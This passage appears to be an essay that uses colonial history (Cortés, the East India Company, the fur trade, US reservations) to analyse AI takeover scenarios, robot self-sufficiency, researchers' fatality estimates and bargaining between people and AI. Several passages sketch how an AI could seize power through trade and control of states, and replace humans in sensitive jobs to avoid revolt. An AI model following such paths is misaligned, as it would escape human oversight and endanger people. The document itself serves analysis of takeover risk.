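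After the conquest, the Spaniards in Mexico left many local rulers in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labor. They didn't speak the languages and were far too few to run the country. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies. The Tlaxcalans did keep their own government in return for their help, and in 1591 the crown gave noble privileges to some 400 Tlaxcalan families who agreed to settle the northern frontier. But the crown also collected tribute from the Tlaxcalans, and disease killed them much as it killed their neighbors.

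Kokotajlo's cases show that a small group can take power by using the people it means to rule, but they don't show how often such attempts work. He chose famous successes, and he says he is not a historian. He knows of perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other Spanish parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

### From trader to government

The East India Company came to rule more slowly. For most of the 150 years after its founding in 1600, it bought cotton, silk and spices at ports where Indian rulers let it trade, paying largely in silver. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 Company soldiers, about two-thirds of them Indian, against the much larger army of the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. Clive had made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, and with Bengal's leading bankers. Most of the nawab's army did not fight, and the Company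 made Mir Jafar nawab.

In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring provinces. The Company could now buy Bengal's cloth with taxes collected there. Taxes also paid for more Indian soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. By the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of around 200,000, most of them Indian. In 1833 Parliament ordered it to stop all trading but let it continue to govern.

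An AI could follow a similar path. It might begin with trade, earning money online and paying people to do what it couldn't. If it came to control a state's payments, police or army, it could start taking the labor it had been buying.

Living under a government that needed taxpayers gave Bengal's weavers little protection. The East India Company had wanted their cloth, and had often forced them to sell it cheaply. Then British mills began to spin and weave cotton by machine. British exports of cotton cloth to India rose from under a million yards in 1814 to more than 50 million in 1835. Indian handloom weaving never disappeared, but a great many weavers and spinners lost their living, and the government did nothing to keep British cloth out. It kept ruling India because it still needed peasants to pay the land tax, but it no longer needed the weavers' cloth.

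Relying on Indian soldiers was also dangerous. In 1857 most of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the British took more than a year to put down the rebellion, with the help of other Indian troops. Afterward the British raised their share of the soldiers in India from about one in six to about one in three and kept control of most of the artillery. An AI that feared a strike or a revolt would have a similar motive to replace people in the most sensitive jobs first, such as guarding data centers and running power grids. It might do so even where robots cost more than human workers.

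### Why we don't trade with ants

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks humans don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want. Ants could clean places we can't reach, mend cracks, carry tiny objects, and leave our kitchens when asked. Grace estimates that a million of them would eat only about two kilograms of food a day, so we could easily feed them in exchange. An AI can talk to people, so it could hire them. Grace therefore rejects the comparison with ants, which people sometimes use to argue that AI will ignore us.

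The conquistadors' experience supports Grace's argument. Cortés could make alliances because he had interpreters, above all Malintzin, a native woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. At first she translated Nahuatl into Maya, and a shipwrecked Spaniard translated the Maya into Spanish for Cortés. An AI already speaks nearly every widely used language and could negotiate with millions of people at once.

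But being able to talk with humans isn't enough reason for an AI to use their labor if something else does the work more efficiently. People replaced messengers on horseback with more efficient methods even though they still understood horses. An AI able to design its own machines could build one for each job, and the machine would probably use less energy than a person. It would also be less likely to sabotage its employer. An employer might reasonably stop using human workers altogether if one in a hundred tried to smash the equipment.

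The Cherokee had no trouble making themselves understood. They published a newspaper in Cherokee and English from 1828, and they took their case against Georgia to the US Supreme Court, which ruled in 1832 that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The government removed most of the Cherokee anyway, because settlers wanted the land and planters already had enslaved workers. Grace explains why an AI might employ people who can do something it can't. How long that would protect them depends on how hard they are to replace.

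### What AI still needs people to do

AI is taking over computer work fastest. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a product or building a simple game, and measures the share of projects on which evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

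Each project in the index ends with a file that someone can send over the internet. The index leaves out work that requires dealing with a client or a team during the project, and it doesn't measure whether an agent could keep a factory supplied for a year. It also leaves out physical work, for which an AI would depend on people most.

General-purpose language models have begun to control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice runs and could keep the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

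GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Repair work often involves soft or slippery objects, and nothing in a simulation wears out or breaks down. Still, this is quick progress. In Anthropic's earlier tests, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, and they couldn't control a humanoid without a separate controller trained in advance.

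Robots have also started doing small jobs on real production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial ran, how many attempts it included or how fast the line was moving. If the 96% is per bracket, a robot handling 1,000 brackets a day would get about 40 wrong, and someone would have to fix them.

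Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that robots' relative capabilities, measured by the best system's odds of beating an older robot model called π0, rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. Those odds are now 104 to 1, but the win rate rose only from about 92% to 99%. The share of benchmark tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time is easier to interpret, and it rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

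Whether an AI would use human labor depends on cost as much as skill. If the recent pace continues, Playground expects the best system to finish 90% of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each. A person earning $30 an hour costs $2.50 for a five-minute task. At those prices an AI would still do better to hire the person, though the cost of robots has been falling and the cost of human labor has not.

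### When AI could do without people

Cotra has proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI, which would be reached when AI systems and their robots could keep the power on, repair themselves, and continue making chips and copies of themselves if every human died. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that this could happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

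Lee and Cotra disagree more about robots than about AI's intelligence. Lee doubts that anyone is close to building a robot with the touch, stamina and durability of a human body. A robot that costs a million dollars, runs for two hours and needs repairs after a few days can't replace a person who can work for 30 years. Cotra thinks that robots mainly lack good brains, and that better AI would make the robot bodies already in production much more useful.

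Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* provides some evidence for Cotra's view. It is an interview with a roboticist who designed test tasks that robots completed within months. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. This weakens Lee's doubts about robot hands, but not those about durability and repair.

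A simple calculation shows how much durability matters. Suppose factories make 10,000 usable humanoids in the first year and double their output every year. The table gives the years in which the number of working humanoids would pass 10 million and 100 million.

| Each robot lasts | 10 million working | 100 million working |
|---|---|---|
| indefinitely | year 10 | year 14 |
| one year | year 11 | year 15 |
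| one week | year 17 | year 20 |

If output doubled every year, robots that lasted a year would delay self-sufficiency by only one year. Robots that lasted a week would delay it by six or seven years, and in year 17 factories would have to make about 655 million of them, roughly seven times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year. Doubling for that long seems very unlikely, so Lee is right that fragile robots could delay self-sufficiency for decades. But robots would not have to become nearly as durable as people.

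Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but its machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a very advanced AI might skip humanoid robots and design tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee is more doubtful that this could happen quickly.

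An AI ruler could keep control without being fully self-sufficient. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. The AI would need people's physical labor but not their skills, so it could replace anyone who refused with almost anyone else.

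Cotra wants researchers to measure how many people AI depends on and to track the number as it falls. Lee expects the number to stay high, because people will still have to be at the mine in Chile when a machine breaks down and to climb telephone poles. Cotra thinks that if the number did fall to a few thousand, an AI might get by with a small group of people it had coerced or won over, without needing to govern a country.

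In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of any industry:

- At *adequacy*, machines can just about keep production going without people.
- At *parity*, losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people.
- At *supremacy*, production would go up if the people left.

She applies these to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy and might reach supremacy in about five years. Production would follow as AI systems learned physical skills and companies built enough robots.

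An AI could survive without people once production reached adequacy, but it would still lose most of its output if it killed them. People would be worth less to it than their food only at supremacy. Between those two dates, an AI that cared only about output would keep people working unless it thought they might overthrow it. This period could be dangerous for people even though they were still useful, because the AI could survive without them.

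Even without a takeover, wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of that at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, but after a takeover, the AI would decide whether they received any.

### The end of the fur trade

Western Canada shows what can happen when newcomers who have long depended on native people stop needing them.

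From 1670 the Hudson's Bay Company claimed Rupert's Land, the vast territory that drains into Hudson Bay, under an English royal charter, but it had only a few scattered trading posts there. Cree, Assiniboine and other native hunters trapped the beaver, and native people guided the traders and supplied much of their food, including pemmican, a mixture of dried bison meat and fat. The Company had no cheaper way of getting furs and little interest in bringing in farmers, who would drive away the game.

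This dependence sometimes saved lives. When smallpox spread up the Missouri River in 1837, William Todd, a Company trader with medical training, began vaccinating Cree at Fort Pelly, and the Company sent vaccine to other posts. Many of the people it reached escaped the epidemic. The American Fur Company also needed native hunters, but its steamboat had carried the disease upriver. The Mandan, who lived by the Missouri and had no vaccine, fell from perhaps 1,600 people to fewer than 150.

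Over the next half century, native hunters became much less valuable to the newcomers, while their land became more valuable. Fashionable men in Europe switched from beaver hats to silk ones. Hunters killed so many bison that the herds had all but vanished from the Canadian plains by 1879. A railway across the prairies, completed in 1885, made it possible to sell wheat grown there to the rest of the world.

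In 1870 the Company gave up Rupert's Land to Canada for £300,000 and a right to one-twentieth of the fertile land, so it now stood to profit when farmers arrived. Manitoba had about 12,000 people that year, most of them Métis, a people of mixed native and European descent who had worked in the trade for generations. By 1891 it had more than 150,000, and most were settlers.

Between 1871 and 1877 the Canadian government signed seven treaties in which native peoples, as the government understood the terms, gave up most of the land in return for reserves and yearly payments. One treaty promised help in a famine, but when the bison disappeared, officials withheld food to make Cree bands move to reserves away from the railway. The historian James Daschuk has documented how hunger and tuberculosis then killed thousands on the plains. When smallpox struck in 1837, the Cree had been under a company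 that wanted them healthy enough to hunt, but the government in power during the famine some 40 years later wanted their land for wheat.

The government had changed as well as the economy, so native people's usefulness was not the only difference. If the Company had still ruled the plains in 1880, it might have fed its old suppliers. But it had sold the territory partly because furs no longer justified the expense of governing it, and it profited from the land sales that followed. Farther north, where the land was unsuitable for wheat, native people kept trapping for the Company well into the twentieth century and remained the majority in many districts.

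### A stable state or a stage

British rule in India lasted nearly two centuries, and the British never found anyone else to farm the country. It ended because Indians won independence. Ruling a people for their labor can therefore be stable, in the sense that the ruler has no reason to get rid of them unless a cheaper substitute for their labor appears.

An AI that wanted ever more output would be unlikely to keep relying on human labor. It could manufacture robots to do the work, whereas the British had no way to manufacture Indian peasants. The people working for the AI would help train their replacements, which Cree hunters never had to do for the Hudson's Bay Company. Companies now train many robots by having a person remotely operate one through the same task hundreds of times.

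For an AI like that, ruling people for their labor is better seen as a temporary stage. The stage could end within about a decade if Cotra is right, but if Lee is right it could last for two generations, long enough for people to organize, strike or take back control, as Indians did. Even after that stage, an AI that wanted little land might leave people where they were, as the Company did in the north.

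Two hundred years of fur trading did not help the plains Cree much once the trade ended, partly because they had to negotiate so late. By the time they signed their treaties in the 1870s, the bison were running out and the Company had already sold its claim. The Cree could probably have got better terms a century earlier, when traders would have starved without them.

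## The case that people would be spared or bargained with

In northern Canada, newcomers mostly left native people in place where the land was unsuitable for wheat. Some people who study AI think humanity could end up in a similar position. They accept that an advanced AI might have no use for human workers, but they doubt that it would behave like a settler. It might lose so little by leaving people alone that even a slight reason to do so would be enough, or it might expect to lose less by bargaining than by fighting.

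### What sparing people would cost

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt quantifies the first argument. He supposes that AIs have seized effectively all power and are expanding their industry as fast as they can. By default, that expansion would kill everyone, for example by heating the planet until the oceans boiled. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month. Because the universe is expanding, each month of delay puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but Greenblatt thinks the loss would be well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually use.

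A very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough to save people, though not necessarily the world they live in. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would also take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, but the AI could use even less by ruining the planet and keeping people in shelters. The British did something similar in Tasmania when they exiled the surviving palawa to Flinders Island. Storing people as computer simulations of their brains might take only a trillionth.

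Greenblatt nonetheless expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He considers three ways it could happen.

| Cause of death | Toll | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or wants to alter them beyond recognition | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
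| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | a quarter of people, on average | 5% |

The three chances of extinction combine to 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or 22%, close to his rounded figure. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the total to about half.

To estimate whether people would survive the AI's industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that it cares at least slightly about keeping them alive. Slight concern would not save them if the AI were very impatient, were racing other AIs, or never got around to something so unimportant to it. He puts the chance that the AI's concern would not be enough at about 15%, after allowing for AIs that care much more. People would then be safe from expansion in 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, of cases. He raises this to about 75% because some AIs might not want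 to expand quickly.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, had given similar estimates in a comment under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals as odd as treating fictional characters well.

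Christiano worried more about conflict between AIs than about indifference. AIs as a group would gain almost nothing by growing a few days faster, but the extra speed might decide which of two rivals won. An AI facing a rival could therefore strip the Earth even if it would have preferred to leave people alone.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In 2026 John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI, objected that a hostile superintelligence would be unlikely to kill only half of humanity. He argued that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back as hard as they could, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

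His estimates cover all futures with superintelligence, including those in which it never takes over:

- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%
- a 29% chance that it kills everyone, or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo

Levin says this works out to about 89% of people dying, on average, if AI takes over. We get the same number if we assume that takeovers make up the last two groups and that half of people die in the middle one: (29 + 4) / 37 = 89%. On that reading, people keep control in most of his outcomes with few deaths, and he is much more pessimistic than Greenblatt about how many people would die in a takeover.

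Colonial conquest seldom ended at either of Levin's extremes. Of the 14 native populations compared earlier, three had no lasting fall and one, on Hispaniola, fell by more than 99%. The other ten fell by amounts in between, often more than 80%. Native people fought back in most of these places, and the conquerors usually stopped killing once resistance was over and they had the land they wanted. But the conquerors fought with muskets and rifles, and many survivors lived where troops could not easily reach them. Levin's argument is about an enemy with more power than it needs, so the colonial record can't settle it.

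### Whether the AI would care at all

Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could spare people using a tiny share of its resources, but he doesn't think this shows that it would. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had a fortune of $170 billion when Yudkowsky was writing, and the same share of that is $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Likewise, an AI collecting all the Sun's energy would have no reason to let the Earth's share through unless it wanted something that lived there.

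Readers pointed out that Arnault gives to charity, by one estimate about $100 million, or 0.1% of his wealth at the time. Yudkowsky answered that rich people give for their own reasons, and that an AI might also spend a thousandth of its resources on strange projects, none of them involving people. He added that if it did want people alive, it wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

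The two sides largely agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing people, so whether people survive depends almost entirely on whether the AI would care about them even slightly. Greenblatt agrees that a completely indifferent AI would let everyone die, and his 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion matches his 15% chance that the AI doesn't care. One reader of his post put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10 to 15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keeping his other numbers raises the chance of extinction from about 25% to about 90%.

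The reader reasoned that an AI would care about actual people, in a way they would want, only if its developers had got a great deal right, and that such developers would probably have prevented the takeover too. Soares, who has worked with Yudkowsky for years, likewise thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it share human values. An AI that cared about something vaguely human might replace people with creatures it liked better.

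Christiano finds this far too confident. There are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that made it, and few minds have goals simple enough to rule them all out. Training on human writing may make some concern for people more likely, but it doesn't resolve Soares's worry about what form that concern would take.

Greenblatt and Christiano also think someone else might reward an AI for keeping people alive. The AI might one day meet aliens who wanted humans to exist, or it might engage in "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate each do what they predict the other would reward. Soares accepts that an AI might save records of human brains to sell to aliens, but he counts people who are killed as dead even if their brains have been recorded.

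He also says that even an indifferent AI might want people gone, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. A commenter replied that guarding people would be easy, since several AI guards for each person would not take many more resources than feeding that person.

### Why settle instead of fighting

Greenblatt leaves out AIs that gain power by making deals with people and mostly honoring those deals. Matthew Barnett, who argued with Kokotajlo about the conquistadors and now works at the AI company Mechanize, thinks such deals are the most likely outcome. In 2024 he explained why in comments under Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), which shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung.

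Barnett relies on a standard economic account of war. Fighting destroys things both sides want, so some division of those things must leave both better off than a war would. This holds even if the two sides dislike each other and share no values. Barnett notes that people who expect war with AI often expect genetically enhanced humans to trade peacefully with everyone else. They attribute the difference to shared values, but in the economic account both sides keep the peace because war would destroy things they want.

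Suppose people and an AI are dividing 100 units of resources, and a war would cost each side 5.

| AI's chance of winning | Least that people would accept | Most that the AI would give them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | 45 |
| 90% | 5 | 15 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 |

A deal is possible in every row, as Barnett says, but people get less as the AI grows stronger. When the AI is certain to win, they can demand no more than a war would cost it, which is the main point of one reply to Barnett. If better weapons cut that cost to 0.01, people could get at most 0.01. The cost of removal protected native people in the same way in the earlier comparison of keeping and removing them.

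The table also assumes both sides agree on the odds. The cryptographer Wei Dai, replying to Barnett, imagined an AI that thinks it has a 99% chance of winning while people think their own chance is 50%. With the same costs of war, people would insist on at least 45 units and the AI would offer no more than 6. Dai added that economists still disagree about why wars happen, so their models don't justify much confidence. Barnett accepted that a war could plausibly start this way, but not that it was the default outcome.

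Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the same kind of model but is less hopeful. He argues that two well-known causes of war are especially likely between people and AI. People would have trouble judging what an AI could do, and neither side could easily commit to keeping a deal. An AI that grew stronger every month would soon be able to demand better terms. People might protect themselves with a device that destroyed resources if the AI cheated, but they would have to build it before the AI was strong enough to stop them.

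Another problem is that the people who decide on a war may not suffer its losses. The American Conservative reports that after the Civil War, the careers and budgets of US Army officers depended on continued fighting with native people. A war could therefore be wasteful for the country and still benefit the officers who ran it.

### What people would need

Barnett has suggested that people might still be well off if they had only a tiny share of all resources, such as 0.01%. The reply to him estimates that humanity would need over 5% of the world's land just to live as densely as people do in Bangladesh, with 1,300 to the square kilometer. For 8.3 billion people that is

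8.3 billion / 1,300 = 6.4 million square kilometers,

or 4.3% of all land. It comes to 4.7% without Antarctica and about 6% of habitable land, so the estimate is roughly right. The reply treats this as room for housing, since farming now takes up about a third of the world's land. But Bangladesh also grows most of its own food at that density, on very fertile soil. With good enough land, people might manage on not much more than 5%, though most would live far more poorly than they do now.

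By contrast, 0.01% of the world's land is about 15,000 square kilometers. If everyone lived there, each square kilometer would hold more than 550,000 people, over ten times as many as in Manila. Barnett may well be right about the distant future, because an economy 10,000 times the size of today's could give people as much as they have now with 0.01% of its output. The danger comes earlier, while the AI can build only on Earth and people need a large part of it.

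According to the reply, people probably could not make the AI lose or use up resources worth as much as 5% of the land in removing them. Using a few engineered diseases would take far less. Even all the world's nuclear weapons might not destroy enough to matter to an AI that had spread widely.

Some economists think people would have other ways to protect themselves. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. If people can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI limits what it takes to avoid driving them away. If there is only one AI but it is patient, it taxes people lightly enough that they keep producing, as a colony of rule does. Even an AI with no stake in their future can't steal what they haven't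 yet made, so people could refuse to produce more than they needed until it paid in advance.

The last idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa before colonial rule, where armed traders from the coast could easily rob villages in the interior. The villagers kept little worth stealing and made the traders pay first and come back later for the goods. According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires a shortsighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

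The model assumes that the AI wants what people produce. A patient AI with robots could mine the zinc itself, so a strike wouldn't hurt it and would free it from having to deal with people. If it also wanted the land they lived on, patience would give it more reason to remove them, because it would care more about the future years of use it would gain.

### American reservations

The United States often left native people part of the land and promised in treaties that they could keep it, which is what Greenblatt and Barnett hope an AI would do. It had reason to bargain because native people could make war expensive and settlers had plenty of other land. But as with the Treaty of Waitangi, nobody could force the stronger side to keep its promises.

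In 1887, tribes held 138 million acres, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Native American Ownership and Governance of Natural Resources*. That year, the General Allotment Act let the government divide this land among individuals.

| | Native land, acres | Share of the contiguous states |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 138 million | 7.3% |
| 1934 | 48 million | 2.5% |
| Today, in federal trust | 56 million | 3.0% |

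Native people lost 90 million acres, 65% of their land, in 47 years. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss at more than 86 million acres.

The government usually gave each member of a tribe 80 or 160 acres, and it often declared the rest "surplus" and opened it to homesteaders. On a hypothetical reservation of a million acres with 2,000 members, plots of 160 acres would take up 320,000 acres and leave 680,000 for outsiders. According to *The Legacy of Allotment on Contemporary Native Agriculture*, native people lost about 60 million acres this way. They later lost another 26 million through sales and because the government stopped holding plots in trust, usually after 25 years. The owners then had to pay state and local taxes, and many who could not pay lost their land.

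Many supporters of allotment believed they were helping native people, who they thought would do better as private farmers than in communities that owned land together. Their concern was real, but they had their own idea of what was good for native people. Soares fears something similar from an AI that cares a little about people.

The country as a whole hardly needed the reservations, because the government still had hundreds of millions of acres of public land to give away. But homesteaders and railroad companies still wanted the land in particular reservations. Christiano's competing AIs would be in much the same position. Sparing people might take up less than a billionth of the AIs' combined resources and still deprive one AI of the site it needed to beat a rival.

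Reservations protected native people's lives better than their land. The native population was lowest around 1900, when most reservations already existed. By 1930 it had grown to more than 330,000, even while native people were losing most of the land they had left. If an AI treated people this way, they might survive on a shrinking share of the Earth.

Congress ended allotment in 1934, and native land losses largely stopped, but little of the land has come back. The U.S. Department of the Interior spent $1.69 billion in the ten years from 2012 to buy the equivalent of 3 million acres for tribes, but it bought the land from individual native owners rather than from outsiders. After three or four generations of inheritance, some plots had more than 100 owners.

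### When reserved land became valuable

Native people were most likely to keep land that was poor for farming. The US government generally didn't divide the reservations with the worst farmland into individual plots, partly because allotment was meant to turn native people into farmers. The Navajo reservation, most of it dry grazing country, grew from about 3.5 million acres in 1868 to some 17 million today.

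The Sioux fared much worse over the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota. Under their leader Red Cloud, they fought the US Army well enough in 1866 and 1867 to get a favorable treaty in 1868. According to the Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw, the government set aside a large reservation, including the Black Hills, for their "absolute and undisturbed use". It also agreed that the Sioux would give up land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. At first the army kept prospectors out.

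An army expedition confirmed in 1874 that there was gold in the Black Hills. The next year a government commission offered the Sioux $6 million for the land, or $400,000 a year in rent. The Sioux knew about the gold and asked for at least $70 million. A court later valued the land at $17.1 million, about three times the government's offer and a quarter of the Sioux's price. After the talks failed, President Ulysses Grant secretly decided that the army would stop keeping miners out.

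War followed in 1876. The Sioux and their allies destroyed Custer's command at the Little Bighorn that June, but the victory did not get them better terms. Although the Sioux could still inflict serious losses on the army, they could no longer feed themselves through a winter without the government's help. In August, Congress refused to pay for any more food for them until they gave up the hills. The army took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered, which left them dependent on government rations. Only 10% of the men signed the new agreement, but Congress made it law anyway in February 1877, less than nine years after the treaty.

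Legal rights to valuable land did not always protect native people either. The Osage of Oklahoma kept the rights to their oil when the government divided their reservation in 1906, and by the early 1920s they were among the richest people in the world. White neighbors then murdered at least two dozen of them, often to inherit their shares of the oil income.

Legal protection did become stronger. Since 1938 companies have needed a tribe's consent to lease minerals on its land, and Congress no longer breaks up reservations when coal or oil is found on them. This protection came after native people had become citizens in 1924, although several states kept many of them from voting until 1948 or later. It also came after outsiders had taken most of the land they wanted.

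The Sioux spent decades trying to get their case heard. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus 5% annual interest from 1877, a total of about $105 million. The Sioux had asked for the Black Hills back and refused the money. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* says the award has since grown to more than $2 billion.
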